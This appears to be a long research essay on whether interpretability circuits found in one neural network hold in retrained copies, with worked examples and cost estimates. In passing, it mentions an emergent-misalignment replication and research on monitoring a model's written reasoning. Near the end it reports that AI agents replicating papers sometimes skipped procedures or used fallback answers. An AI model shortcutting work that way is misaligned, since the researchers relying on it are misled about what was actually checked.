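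Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies matrices, which are square tables of numbers. In this branch of mathematics, a representation assigns a matrix to every rearrangement so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combination. The "sign" representation needs only one number, which is 1 for an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number. Each swap in the example above has the value −1, and (−1) × (−1) = 1, as it should be for two swaps. This narrows the answer to half of the 120. The "standard" representation uses 4-by-4 matrices and tells all 120 apart. On this account, the network works in three steps:

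1. Look up the matrices for x and y.
2. Multiply them.
3. Compare the product with the matrix of each possible answer and give the best match the highest score.

In the network they studied most closely, these two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the scores. Removing the part of the neurons' output that matched the 4-by-4 product raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing (about 4.8).

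Chughtai and colleagues then tested the account on 56 networks, covering seven groups and two architectures, with four seeds for each combination. They also trained the S5 network from 50 seeds. All the networks fitted the general account, but which representations they learned varied with the seed. Most S5 networks learned two representations, typically sign and standard, and some learned more. The transformers consistently learned fewer representations than the simpler networks, despite having more parameters. Chughtai and colleagues took this as evidence for weak universality, in which networks share a family of solutions, and against strong universality, in which they all learn the same features and circuits. They concluded that "interpreting a single network is insufficient for understanding behavior across networks".

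In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same design but came to a different conclusion. They trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, which is the same task with six objects. They found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except in the sign representation, where each matrix is a single number. Instead, many neurons detect whether a certain object ends up in a certain place.

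For example, object 1 ends up in place 5 only if the first rearrangement moves it to some place and the second moves the object in that place to place 5. A neuron can test this by adding one number from each of two tables. In a worked example, the first table contains 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for the five places where object 1 could go, and the second contains −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 for the five places from which place 5 could be filled. If both are place 2, the sum is 2 − 2 = 0. If object 1 goes to place 2 but place 5 is filled from place 4, the sum is 2 + 2 = 4 and the neuron is active, which rules out object 1 in place 5. Negative sums also mean a mismatch, but the neuron outputs zero for them, so another neuron with the signs reversed is needed to detect them. Twenty-five such checks, one for each combination of object and place, identify the answer by elimination.

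The rearrangements that put a given object in a given place are an example of a coset. More than 99.2% of the neurons in the 228 networks had values that clustered by coset, most of them almost perfectly. In 126 of the 128 S5 networks, removing the neurons that didn't fit this pattern left accuracy unchanged. Stander and colleagues also replaced max(0, s) with the absolute value of s, which lets a single neuron detect every mismatch. The average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, a drop there is no reason to expect under the matrix account.

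The team that proposed the coset explanation argued that most of the earlier evidence would look the same in a network that uses cosets, because the number of cosets two rearrangements share correlates with the scores that matrix multiplication would give. The two teams had trained about 330 networks between them, but training more couldn't settle their dispute about what each network was doing, because every new one would have fitted both sets of observations.

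### A third explanation and a stricter test

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both teams had missed. The 4-by-4 matrices act on a space that contains five evenly spaced vectors, and each matrix shuffles these vectors just as its rearrangement shuffles the five objects. Each neuron uses one pair of vectors, and a complete circuit covers all 25 pairs. This explains why the neuron's numbers come from a representation, as Chughtai and colleagues found. It also explains why they are constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues found, since all rearrangements that move a vector to the same place give the same number.

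To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned them into proofs of the network's accuracy:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised version of the trained network.
2. For each pair of inputs, calculate the margin by which the idealised version prefers the right answer.
3. Calculate the largest possible gap between the real network's scores and the idealised ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than the gap. The real network must get these right.

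For instance, if the margin is 5 and the gap is at most 3, the right answer is certain. If the gap could be as large as 8, the proof guarantees nothing for that pair. Running the network on all 14,400 pairs would also give its accuracy, but that requires no understanding of how it works. A good explanation should therefore guarantee a high accuracy in less time.

| Explanation | Networks its authors trained | Average guaranteed accuracy on 100 new S5 networks |
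|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication (Chughtai and colleagues) | 56 over seven groups, plus 50 seeds on S5 | No useful guarantee obtained |
| Cosets (Stander and colleagues) | 128 on S5 and 100 on S6 | 0% |
| Shuffled vectors (Wu and colleagues) | 100 on S5 | 50.4% |

The proofs based on shuffled vectors took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every pair. Their guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was close to 100% for about half the networks and zero for most of the others. The team inspected the networks and found that 45% departed from the explanation, for example by leaving out some of the 25 pairs. Networks with one kind of departure also had higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had by chance led them to a poorer solution.

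All the networks still had the regularities that the two earlier teams reported. A researcher who studied only one network would have had a slightly better than even chance of picking one that fits the new explanation, and might then have assumed that the explanation applied to every copy.

A guarantee of zero is weak evidence against the coset explanation because, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, their translation of the explanation into a proof may have been too pessimistic. They also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network for which the coset explanation cannot be right. The results went in the same direction, so passing those interventions was weaker evidence for the coset explanation than it had seemed.

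Training many copies also let researchers measure how often each solution appears, which they can't do with a single network. Over their 50 seeds, Chughtai and colleagues saw the standard representation much more often than another one that also uses 4-by-4 matrices, and they couldn't explain why. Wu and colleagues explained the difference by the number of neurons each circuit needs. The smallest set of vectors that the standard representation shuffles has five members, so a circuit needs 25 neurons. For the other representation, the smallest set has ten, so a circuit needs 100. Across all the representations of S5, the frequencies follow the size of these sets rather than the size of the matrices.

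*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) opens with this dispute and describes the third paper as having reconciled the other two. Wu and colleagues claim less, calling their work a step towards unifying the explanations and saying they understand roughly half of the networks they examined.

Rival explanations can pass the same tests even in a small network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They listed its possible circuits and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. Training more copies can't remove this ambiguity, because the rival circuits exist within one set of weights.

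### Clocks and pizzas

Modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, shows how the training setup affects which algorithm appears. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues reported how a small transformer adds numbers modulo 113. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call its method the clock algorithm. The network places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p, p is the number at which counting starts again, and k is a whole number that emerges in training. It then adds the angles. On an ordinary clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their sum, 390°, is the same direction as 30°, which is 1 o'clock. The score for each possible answer c is

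clock score = cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is highest when c is the correct sum. Chughtai and colleagues regard this as a special case of their own account, with matrices that rotate the circle.

Adding angles in this way requires the network to multiply the coordinates of the two points, and attention makes that possible. Zhong and colleagues trained networks to add modulo 59, some of them with attention fixed at a constant value, and these used a different method. A "pizza" network averages the two points, which gives a midpoint inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to detect the line. It can do this with absolute values instead of multiplication. The score is

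pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is zero when the two numbers are opposite each other, as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8 are on a 12-hour clock. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the network can't use the midpoint to distinguish an answer of 8 from 10. Trained networks avoid this problem by using several circles with different values of k. When Zhong and colleagues kept just one circle in a pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles it was 91.4%, while a clock network with three circles was 100% accurate. On each of the pizza network's three main circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

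To see what determines whether a network learns a clock or a pizza, Zhong and colleagues introduced an "attention rate" that runs from 0 (constant attention) to 1 (normal attention). In one-layer transformers of width 128, meaning that a list of 128 numbers represents each token, low rates led to pizzas and high rates to clocks, with a clear switch in between. In wider networks, the switch came at a higher rate. At a width of 1,024, they obtained a pizza even with normal attention, after several tries. In another set of networks, which had no attention, joining the two inputs end to end instead of adding them made solutions without circles more likely.

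Such solutions were common in the transformers too:

| Layers | Networks that placed the numbers on circles |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34.3% |
| 2 | 10.0% |
| 3 | 11.6% |
| 4 | 6.1% |

So the two named algorithms describe only a minority of these networks. Zhong and colleagues used a strict cut-off for a circle, and some of the remaining networks may have come close to it, but others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. The team left those for later study. The percentages come from runs with different attention rates and, for the one-layer networks, different widths, so they don't measure how often each solution would appear if only the seed changed.

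The clock and pizza algorithms may still have something in common. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) presents both as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. In the networks, clusters of neurons act as the divisors. One cluster in a pizza network responds to roughly every fourth number, so a neuron that is strongly active at 20 is also active at 16 and 24. Other clusters have other spacings, and together the clusters identify the answer. A clock network shows the same pattern.

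Clocks and pizzas can therefore count as one algorithm or two, depending on how detailed the description is, as Sun and Toneva's definition of equivalence would suggest. The detailed description is still useful because it predicts that a pizza network with one circle will fail on opposite numbers and that a clock network won't.

### Four copies of a small language model

Comparisons of retrained language models have mostly been less detailed. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, compared four copies of a transformer with 3 million parameters, two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP layers. The copies differed in their starting weights and in the order of their training data. Earlier work had already identified the heads involved in induction:

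| Seed | Previous-token heads | Current-token head | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1, 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.6, 1.7 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.0, 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.1, 1.3 |

Two of the four copies have a pair of induction heads and the other two have only one, so a paper on a single copy could have reported either arrangement as the mechanism. This difference is more informative than the differences in the heads' index numbers, which mean little.

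The team then looked for structure without deciding in advance which heads to study. They made small random changes to the weights and measured, for each head, whether changes that made the model worse overall also made it worse at predicting a particular token. This gave 16 numbers per token, one for each head, which they used to draw a map that places tokens with similar numbers close together.

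All four maps had the same general layout. Tokens that continue a repeated sequence gathered along one side, and spaces that follow other spaces formed a separate "fin". But the fin developed differently. In seeds 1 and 2, some spacing tokens broke away from the main body of the map during training and later rejoined it, which didn't happen in seeds 3 and 4. The team studied only seed 1 closely and doesn't know why the seeds differed. The copies were also judged similar mostly by how their maps and curves look, and similar maps don't prove that the heads carry out the same computation.

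McCann's work on retrained transformers shows that much of the apparent difference between copies, though not all of it, can come from arbitrary labelling at the input and output. When five copies of the small bracket model each learned their own input and output weights, the largest mismatch between their aligned weights was about 7.5. It fell to about 0.5 when the copies shared those input and output weights.

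None of this work traces a full language-model circuit again in every copy, and neither do the seed comparisons by Trott and by Bali and colleagues. The head counts by He and colleagues for ten copies of one Pythia model came closer. Public collections of retrained models make a fuller test possible. For indirect object identification (IOI), researchers would need to find the name movers, S-inhibition heads and other heads of the circuit in each copy, then check how they connect.

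### Why toy results may not carry over

Unlike researchers who study language models, those who study group networks can run every possible input and know the mathematics of the task in advance. Even so, Stander and colleagues described the work as challenging and were surprised by the circuits they found. The proofs that separated the three explanations also depend on an exact description of the whole network, which nobody has for GPT-2.

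Copies of a language model might also vary more or less than copies of a group network. A group network can solve its task with any of several representations, and the training data doesn't determine which, so chance can strongly affect which ones it learns. Ordinary text might favour one solution more strongly, which would make language models more alike. But a language model has many more parts that could share a job, and it learns thousands of tasks at once, so the same behaviour might arise in more ways.

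In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, adding a second layer cut the share of networks with circles from about a third to a tenth on the same task. Depth alone is therefore a reason for caution with GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers.

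## Why do so few papers study more than one network?

Nobody seems to have measured why most circuit papers stop at one network. Most of the evidence is testimony from people who have tried to replicate published work or who run venues for replications. They mainly blame a lack of reward. Some of them were asking for funding or submissions when they wrote, so they had a reason to stress the problem.

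The original authors decide whether to include a second network in their paper, and other researchers decide later whether to test the finding on other networks. Almost all the testimony about rewards concerns the later decision.

### Repeating other people's work earns little credit

One of the researchers behind Miller and colleagues' 2024 reanalysis of the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit said that rerunning an experiment is usually easy if the original code is public. Rewriting the experiment from scratch is much slower, but it exposes bugs and poor design choices that a rerun would repeat. The researcher called this work very time-consuming and often poorly rewarded, and did it mostly because it also helped in building a software library. This is only one person's experience.

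The organisers of the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC) give a similar explanation in *MLRC 2026*, an announcement from the machine learning conference NeurIPS. They say that the field judges papers mainly by novelty, and a replication offers no new architecture, record score or dataset. BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, also says that critical studies of interpretability methods often lack a suitable venue because their scope is narrow.

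Some replications never become papers, so any count based on papers will miss them. For example, one researcher repeated a well-known experiment on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on insecure code makes it behave badly in unrelated ways. The effect persisted after the researcher removed one type of example from the training data, but the only report of this was a comment on Twitter.

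Novelty can't fully explain why the original papers study only one network, though. Testing a new circuit on a second network doesn't make it any less new, and would usually strengthen the paper. More likely, a team with a publishable result from one network gains little by spending more weeks on another. This is an inference, which none of this testimony addresses directly.

### A fellowship that pays for replications

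Second Look Research, a group that replicates AI safety papers, grew out of a complaint on the forum LessWrong. In *zroe1's shortform*, its founder, Zephaniah Roe, reported trouble replicating several well-received safety papers. Roe wrote that one of them was mostly false and had good-looking statistics only because of a very specific evaluation setup. Roe didn't name the paper, so readers couldn't check the claim. One reader warned against confusing false results with real ones that depend on a detail left out of the paper by mistake. Others offered money for replications.

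Roe set out the group's approach in *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*. The team writes the experiment from scratch, following the paper exactly, and then looks for weaknesses, including whether the result is specific to one model or model family. Asked why volunteers couldn't do this for bounties, Roe said that "the incentives aren't there".

Some readers disagreed. One asked for an example from the previous five years in which an early replication would have saved other researchers a lot of effort. Roe offered one, a paper on adversarial training by researchers who had already admitted that parts of it were misleading. Another reader suggested that AI companies privately replicate important results before using them, probably including some in mechanistic interpretability. Roe doubted this but conceded that outsiders can't know. If the reader is right, some cross-network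 tests have not been published.

The group ran its first fellowship in the summer of 2026 at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory. Roe describes the fellows' task as replicating "load-bearing" papers, which other work depends on. One project reproduced all three main claims of a study of toy classifiers. These classifiers store more features than they have dimensions, which makes them easier to fool with slightly altered inputs. The group also found that some of Google's results on monitoring a model's written reasoning still hold for newer models such as GPT-5.5. Neither project traced a published circuit in a second network.

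The fellows ran into incomplete code, code whose settings differed from the paper's, and papers with no public code. Writing up the results sometimes took longer than the engineering. The team believes that researchers rarely rerun old experiments on new models because the work isn't rewarded and is unlikely to become a full publication, so the strongest researchers have better options. Some people will do replications when paid, as the fellowship showed. But because the fellowship supplied some credit, money and time, we can't tell which of these was the main obstacle before.

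### Each new network is a new investigation

Studying a second network also takes a lot of work, because researchers have to trace the circuit again from the start. Merullo and colleagues did this for IOI in GPT-2 medium, and it took a separate paper.

Some steps rely on judgement and can't simply be copied from one network to another. In their 2024 study of how recalled facts compete with copied text, Ortu and colleagues chose which attention heads to alter largely by inspecting their effects. They settled on two heads in GPT-2 small and three in Pythia 6.9B. In their replication, Dotsinski and colleagues call the choice of heads, their number and the scaling factor somewhat arbitrary. They found no equally obvious set of heads in Llama 3.1 8B, so they tried several changes, and it isn't clear which of these counts as the same experiment.

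The second network may not show the behaviour. In Jacopin's rhyme-planning study, the small models never rhymed when given bare prompts, and reached a rhyme rate of 78% only after Jacopin wrote prompts that led them into it. The new code also had bugs. An earlier analysis reported that rhyme features were active just before the rhyming word, but the software was reading from the wrong place in the model, and the activity at the right place was exactly zero. In another comparison, a mistake in ranking features made a transcoder look useless when it could raise a word's probability by about 0.9.

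Even after the extra work, a second network may only complicate the findings. Jacopin points out that a researcher who studied the Qwen3 models with the main public transcoders would have called the steering effect marginal, while one who studied only Gemma would have called it dramatic. Researchers with a clean result from one network therefore have a reason not to test another, or not to report it if they do. How often this happens is unknown, because the dropped networks don't appear in the literature.

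### Why GPT-2 small keeps coming back

Four of the eleven findings in the tally came mainly from GPT-2 small. Miller and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues, Goodfire, and Anani and colleagues later used it to re-examine known circuits or to test new methods. Each study makes the next one easier because it provides prompts, code and published numbers that other researchers can check their results against. For example, a method that fails to find the known name movers in GPT-2 small probably has a bug. Researchers can't run that check on a less familiar network, because nobody knows what the method should find there.

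That is a good reason to start with GPT-2 small, but existing software also works on other models. Dotsinski and colleagues used one library, TransformerLens, on GPT-2 small, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The developers of another library, NNsight, are turning recent papers into tutorials that researchers can adapt to other models and run on remote machines. So when studies of attention heads stop at one network, habit and convenience seem more likely reasons than a lack of tools.

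Transcoders are a more serious obstacle because someone has to train one for every model. Even for models with public transcoders, Jacopin had no software that could find features by the original method on a single consumer graphics card.

### Closed models and missing settings

The best-documented cause is that some models are closed, including the one behind the original rhyme-planning result, because the evidence for this doesn't depend on what anyone says about their motives.

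Closed weights explain only a small part of why so few papers study more than one network. At least seven of the eleven findings in the tally come from networks that anyone can download, including GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M and Llama 3 8B. A company that keeps its weights closed can also still test its other models.

Missing details can block a replication even when a suitable model is available. Lindsey and colleagues didn't report a number for steering strength, which is how hard they pushed on the features for the planned words, so Jacopin tried eight, from 0.5 to 100. The best was 25 for Gemma and Llama but only 1 for one of the Qwen3 tests, where stronger pushes made the effect smaller.

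The choice of feature mattered even more. In one Qwen3 test, Jacopin replaced the injected feature with one that more closely matched the target word. The largest increase in that word's probability rose from 3.5-fold to 33,860-fold, though the probability stayed below 1%. A replicator who tries only one strength and one feature and sees no effect can't tell whether the mechanism is absent or the settings are wrong.

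### Venues that ask for replications

Researchers have had places to publish replications for some time. Joelle Pineau launched the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge in 2018, and its papers first appeared in *ReScience*, a journal for replications in computational science. In 2023 the challenge moved to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a better-known journal with open reviews. According to NeurIPS, courses such as one at the University of Amsterdam built their curriculum around the challenge. Four of the five people who wrote the Llama 3.1 8B study, which appeared in TMLR, were students at that university. For students, a replication can be a first publication as well as good training, so the poor rewards that put off senior researchers may matter less to them.

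In 2026 the challenge became an official track at NeurIPS. The *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes the track as an experiment. TMLR must first accept a paper, either as submitted or with minor revisions, and a committee then checks whether it suits the track. The organisers want studies that extend findings to new model architectures, and they value failures to reproduce a result as much as confirmations. The first papers are due to be presented in Sydney in December 2026.

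Jacopin's paper was written for a different venue. It addresses four themes (baselines, ablation, generalizability and evaluation) that match those of the BlackboxNLP 2026 Reproducibility Challenge, which is almost certainly the track it mentions. The challenge invites participants to take a published paper and do at least one of the following:

- compare its results with stronger or simpler baselines;
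- remove parts of the method to see which ones matter;
- try it on other models, tasks or tools;
- measure the outcome in another way.

The challenge is part of a new special track on reproducibility at the BlackboxNLP workshop, scheduled alongside EMNLP, a major language-processing conference, in Budapest. Submissions were due at the end of July, and the organisers encouraged negative results.

Reviewers of ordinary papers can also ask for more models, but there seems to be no count of how often they do. Jacopin's reviewers pressed for other changes. One reviewer's objection led Jacopin to test random features at every position, and reviewers also persuaded Jacopin to stop presenting improvisation as a finding. These changes made the paper considerably better but didn't add a network, so review can improve a study without widening its range of models.

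Small grants help too. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, has made 77, mostly for computing costs in projects that include replications.

### What AI agents change

AI agents can now do much of the engineering. The team at Second Look Research says that once it has replicated a paper, adding a new model takes one command or at most one request to Claude. The team still expects to need a person to check and interpret the results.

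Anthropic had agents develop training methods to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in AI models. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones they were developed for, and they outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Agents can make testing on a larger model routine. However, these experiments had benchmarks to show whether a method worked. Without such a score for circuits, someone has to decide whether a head in the new network does the same job as one in the old.

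Agents can also make mistakes that are hard to catch. In *candid thoughts on ReplicationBench*, christine8888, who worked on the benchmark, writes that agents trying to replicate whole scientific papers sometimes skipped a procedure or used a fallback answer. christine8888 admits to missing plenty of these errors. A subtly wrong replication could do more harm than none, because readers would think somebody had checked the finding. NeurIPS has invited studies that test automated replication as well as studies that use it.

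### Is it just sensible to start with one network?

A more charitable explanation is that researchers can't look for a mechanism in a second network until they have a decent description of it in the first, and in a young field it may be rational to spend most of the effort on that description. The dispute over group multiplication supports this view, since closer analysis helped there rather than tests on more networks.

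Poor incentives and a sensible preference for depth would both lead few papers to test a second network when first published, so the tally can't show which is responsible. Later work is more informative. If researchers are putting depth first, tests on other networks should follow once a mechanism is well described and other work starts to rely on it. If incentives are the problem, those tests should stay rare even for influential findings that are easy to check. IOI and greater-than both had follow-ups within about two years, which fits the depth explanation, but they are among the most famous circuits in the field. A fairer test would follow a random sample of circuit papers for several years.

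It would also help to ask authors whether they tried a second network and left it out, and why. If many left out networks that gave messy results, that would point to incentives. If most never tried a second network because they didn't yet understand the first, that would support the charitable explanation.

Agents reduce the labour of studying a second network, which provides another test of whether labour was the obstacle, although new replication tracks arrived at about the same time. The tracks mainly reward separate replication papers, whereas agents also make it easier for authors to add a second network to their original paper. If replication papers become more common but new circuit papers still cover one network, labour was probably not what held the original authors back.

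## What would it cost to test more networks?

If the second network already exists, the computing for a test can cost a few hundred dollars or less. Training nine new copies of a model costs roughly $5,000 to $15,000 if it has 160 million parameters, and about $700,000 to $1 million if it has 12 billion.

Testing a mechanism on another network can require training that network, running the analysis on it, building auxiliary tools such as transcoders, and spending researchers' time. Researchers don't need to train the network if they use a released model of another size or family, but testing another seed requires training a new copy unless someone has already released one.

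### Training new copies

A common rule of thumb gives the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a transformer:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens.

For each token, a parameter takes part in about two operations when the network makes its prediction and about four more when the training software works out how to adjust the weights. The Pythia models trained on 300 billion tokens, so for Pythia-160M the rule gives

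6 × 160 million × 300 billion ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁰ operations.

The A100, a data-centre GPU (the type of chip that trains most neural networks), can do up to 310 trillion operations per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so it is reasonable to assume 40% of that speed. At 124 trillion operations per second, training would take one A100 about 645 hours, or 27 days. Training a 12-billion-parameter model on the same text takes 75 times as much computation.

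Two sets of reported figures show how far off this estimate could be. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) timed the training of several models on the kinds of GPU that universities own. *Pythia* reports the hours used to train its own models. The last column gives the cost of nine copies at $1.60 per GPU-hour, using the lowest and highest number of hours in each row.

| Model | Hours on one A100 by the rule | Hours in the benchmark | Developers' GPU-hours | Cost of nine copies |
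|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 645 | 336 | 1,030 | $4,800–$14,800 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,650 | 1,200 | 2,540 | $17,300–$36,600 |
| Pythia-1B | 4,030 | 1,730 | About 4,600 | $24,900–$66,400 |
| Pythia-12B | 48,400 | Not tested | 72,300 | $697,000–$1,041,000 |

The developers' hours imply that their chips ran at about a quarter of peak speed. Khandelwal and colleagues reached a much higher share of peak speed by searching for the fastest combination of software settings for each model and chip. But they timed only a few training steps on random data and extrapolated, so their figures leave out crashes, restarts and time spent saving checkpoints. A team training its first copies should probably plan for something closer to the developers' hours.

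The A100 price is also approximate. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives $1.60 an hour as the median on-demand price in November 2026 for GPUs released from 2020 to 2023, a group that includes the A100 but also newer chips such as the H100. An H100 costs more to rent per hour but not necessarily more per trained copy. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a transaction price of $2.74 and a median advertised price of $3.53 in mid-October. In the benchmark, one H100 trained Pythia-160M in seven days, half the time an A100 took, so a copy would cost about $460 at the transaction price or $590 at the advertised price, compared with about $540 on an A100.

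Many academics can't rent the hardware, though. Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic researchers in April 2024, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. They relied on their institution's machines, typically one to eight GPUs for days, or sometimes weeks, at a time. Training one copy of Pythia-160M on four A100s takes three days, so training nine would take about a month. Nine copies of Pythia-1B would take more than five months. Only 17% of the respondents trained language models with fewer than a billion parameters from scratch, while 57% used GPUs to analyse models.

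Shorter training runs would cost less. Van der Wal and colleagues found that the linguistic information in Pythia models' internal signals mostly levelled off after about 20 billion tokens, and many known circuits start to form between 2 and 10 billion. Stopping at 20 billion tokens would cut the estimate for one copy of Pythia-160M from 645 hours to 43, or about $70. But heads can change function later in training, as they did in the study by Tigges and colleagues, so short runs could show how often a circuit forms but not whether the finished network still uses the same parts.

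### Copies that already exist

Anyone who can use a public collection avoids the training cost altogether. Van der Wal and colleagues list three collections of language models that differ only in their seeds:

| Collection | Parameters | Training runs | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyPythias | 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million | 10 per size, including the original | 154 per run |
| MultiBERTs | One size, BERT-base | 25 | The final one for every run, and 28 earlier ones for five runs |
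| Stanford's GPT-2 runs | 124 and 355 million | 10 in total | 600 per run |

By the rule of thumb, the 45 runs that PolyPythias added would cost about $40,000 to repeat. The team stopped at 410 million parameters because it had limited computing power. Two of the ten runs at that size (seeds 3 and 4) had sudden jumps in their training loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. A researcher who picked one of them for a single replication might mistake a training problem for evidence against a mechanism.

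Larger copies are harder to find. DataDecide, a collection of OLMo models built to compare training texts, includes 1-billion-parameter models with different starting weights. Another group trained ten copies of Llama-2-7B on 210 billion tokens each, which would cost about $316,000 by the same arithmetic. The group had not released them when van der Wal and colleagues wrote in 2025.

The Stanford runs matter most for the tally because four of its eleven findings come mainly from GPT-2 small, and the smaller Stanford models have the same design. The Stanford group described its runs in 2021, before any of the four papers appeared. OpenAI never released GPT-2's training text, so these models aren't exact retrainings. But researchers could have looked for the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in several of them and compared the results without training anything. The cost of training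 can't explain why none of these four findings has a recorded seed test.

### A fault in some PolyPythias releases

To let researchers study the effects of starting weights and data order separately, the PolyPythias release also includes special versions of Pythia-160M that are meant to change only one of them. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, needed these versions to study how one model can pick up another's preferences from seemingly unrelated data. They found that some of the versions don't differ as intended:

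| Pythia-160M release | Intended difference from the original | What the checkpoints show |
|---|---|---|
| weight-seed1 to 3 | Starting weights only | Neither the starting weights nor the data order differs in practice |
| data-seed1 to 3 | Data order only | Only the data order differs, but it doesn't match the order in full-seed1 to 3 as claimed |
| full-seed1 to 3 (also called seed1 to 3) | Both | The starting weights differ as intended |

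The weight-seed models have different weights at step 0, but at step 1 their weights exactly match those of the original Pythia-160M, so something reset them in between. To check the data order, Tang and colleagues used the fact that a rare token's entry in the model's input table barely changes until the token appears in the training text. The entries still unchanged at an early checkpoint therefore indicate which text the model has seen so far.

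The fault affects any study that used the three weight-seed models to isolate the effect of the starting weights. It also rules out comparing data-seed1 with full-seed1 for that purpose, because their data orders differ too. Studies that used the main PolyPythias runs, such as Trott's, don't depend on the faulty versions, because those runs change both seeds at once. Tang and colleagues checked only 160-million-parameter models, so their check doesn't show whether similar special versions at other sizes have the same problem.

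The weight-seed models still aren't identical to the original. The optimizer, the part of the training software that updates the weights, seems to have kept a record of a first step calculated from the discarded weights. By the end of training, these models' weights were about as far from the original's as those of models trained with a different data order, so even a very small disturbance at the start can lead to clearly different weights.

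Tang and colleagues retrained Pythia-160M with its original starting weights and data order, but on eight GPUs instead of 32, and did not get the same network. They tried two versions of the training software, and the newer one also lowered the learning rate (the size of each update) on a different schedule. Researchers who compare new seeds with the released Pythia-160M could therefore mistake the effects of hardware or software for those of the seed. To avoid this, they need to also retrain the original seed with their own hardware and software, so a study of nine new seeds requires ten training runs.

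### Running the analysis

How much compute an analysis takes depends heavily on the method. Patching every edge separately takes one run per edge for each prompt, and the number of edges grows much faster than the number of layers. GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M both have 12 layers of 12 heads, or roughly 32,000 edges. Pythia-12B has 36 layers of 40 heads, or about 3.1 million edges counted the same way. Each run also takes about 75 times as many operations in the larger model, so patching every edge takes around 7,000 times as much compute.

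Edge attribution patching avoids the first of these increases. It needs two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts, however many edges the model has, so the compute required grows only about 75-fold. EAP-IG needs a few more passes, but their number doesn't depend on model size either.

A single forward pass takes about 2 × parameters × tokens operations. For 1,000 pairs of 15-token prompts, with an A100 again running at 40% of its peak speed, the times would be:

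| Method | Pythia-160M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Patching every edge separately | About 20 minutes | About 2,500 hours |
| Edge attribution patching | Less than a second | About 12 seconds |

Real analyses take longer, because short prompts leave much of the chip idle and the software has to save and replace internal signals. Researchers also have to check the faithfulness of the circuit they find. Even so, these figures show why gradient methods have made circuit searches practical in larger models. Because the estimates can be wrong for individual edges, a sensible compromise is to use them to choose candidate edges and then patch only those.

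Other choices can still greatly increase the computing resources an analysis needs. Tigges and colleagues used EAP-IG but still left out the two largest Pythia models because of the resources required. They analysed 154 checkpoints per model, and at two bytes per weight, that many checkpoints of Pythia-12B would take up about 3.7 terabytes. Checking only whether the finished model contains the circuit requires a single checkpoint of 24 gigabytes.

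The few studies that report their computing used modest amounts. Dotsinski and colleagues ran their experiments on GPT-2 small, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B with one H100. Their final results took 57 hours, and tests and failed runs took another 40.5. At the October rental prices, those 97.5 hours would cost about $270 to $340. Their energy estimate is based on 129 hours, which would cost $350 to $460. Either way, a budget based only on the final runs would have been far too low. They also noted that the CPU, rather than the GPU, mostly limited the speed, so better code could have made the work cheaper.

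Trott ran the whole study of previous-token attention, which covered 576 sets of weights, on a 2022 Mac laptop. This was possible because the largest model had only 410 million parameters and the study involved no interventions. Researchers could use a laptop to find candidate previous-token heads in dozens of seeds, then run causal tests, which require more compute, on only those heads.

Studies that use large commercial models can cost more. Second Look Research expects to pay up to $5,000 to rerun some safety papers on a new model.

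### Building transcoders for each model

Methods that use transcoders also require training new ones for each network. The transcoder Goodfire used for GPT-2 small has 589,824 features. Each feature needs at least 768 weights to detect it and another 768 to write its effect back into the model. The transcoder therefore has at least 906 million weights, about seven times as many as GPT-2 small.

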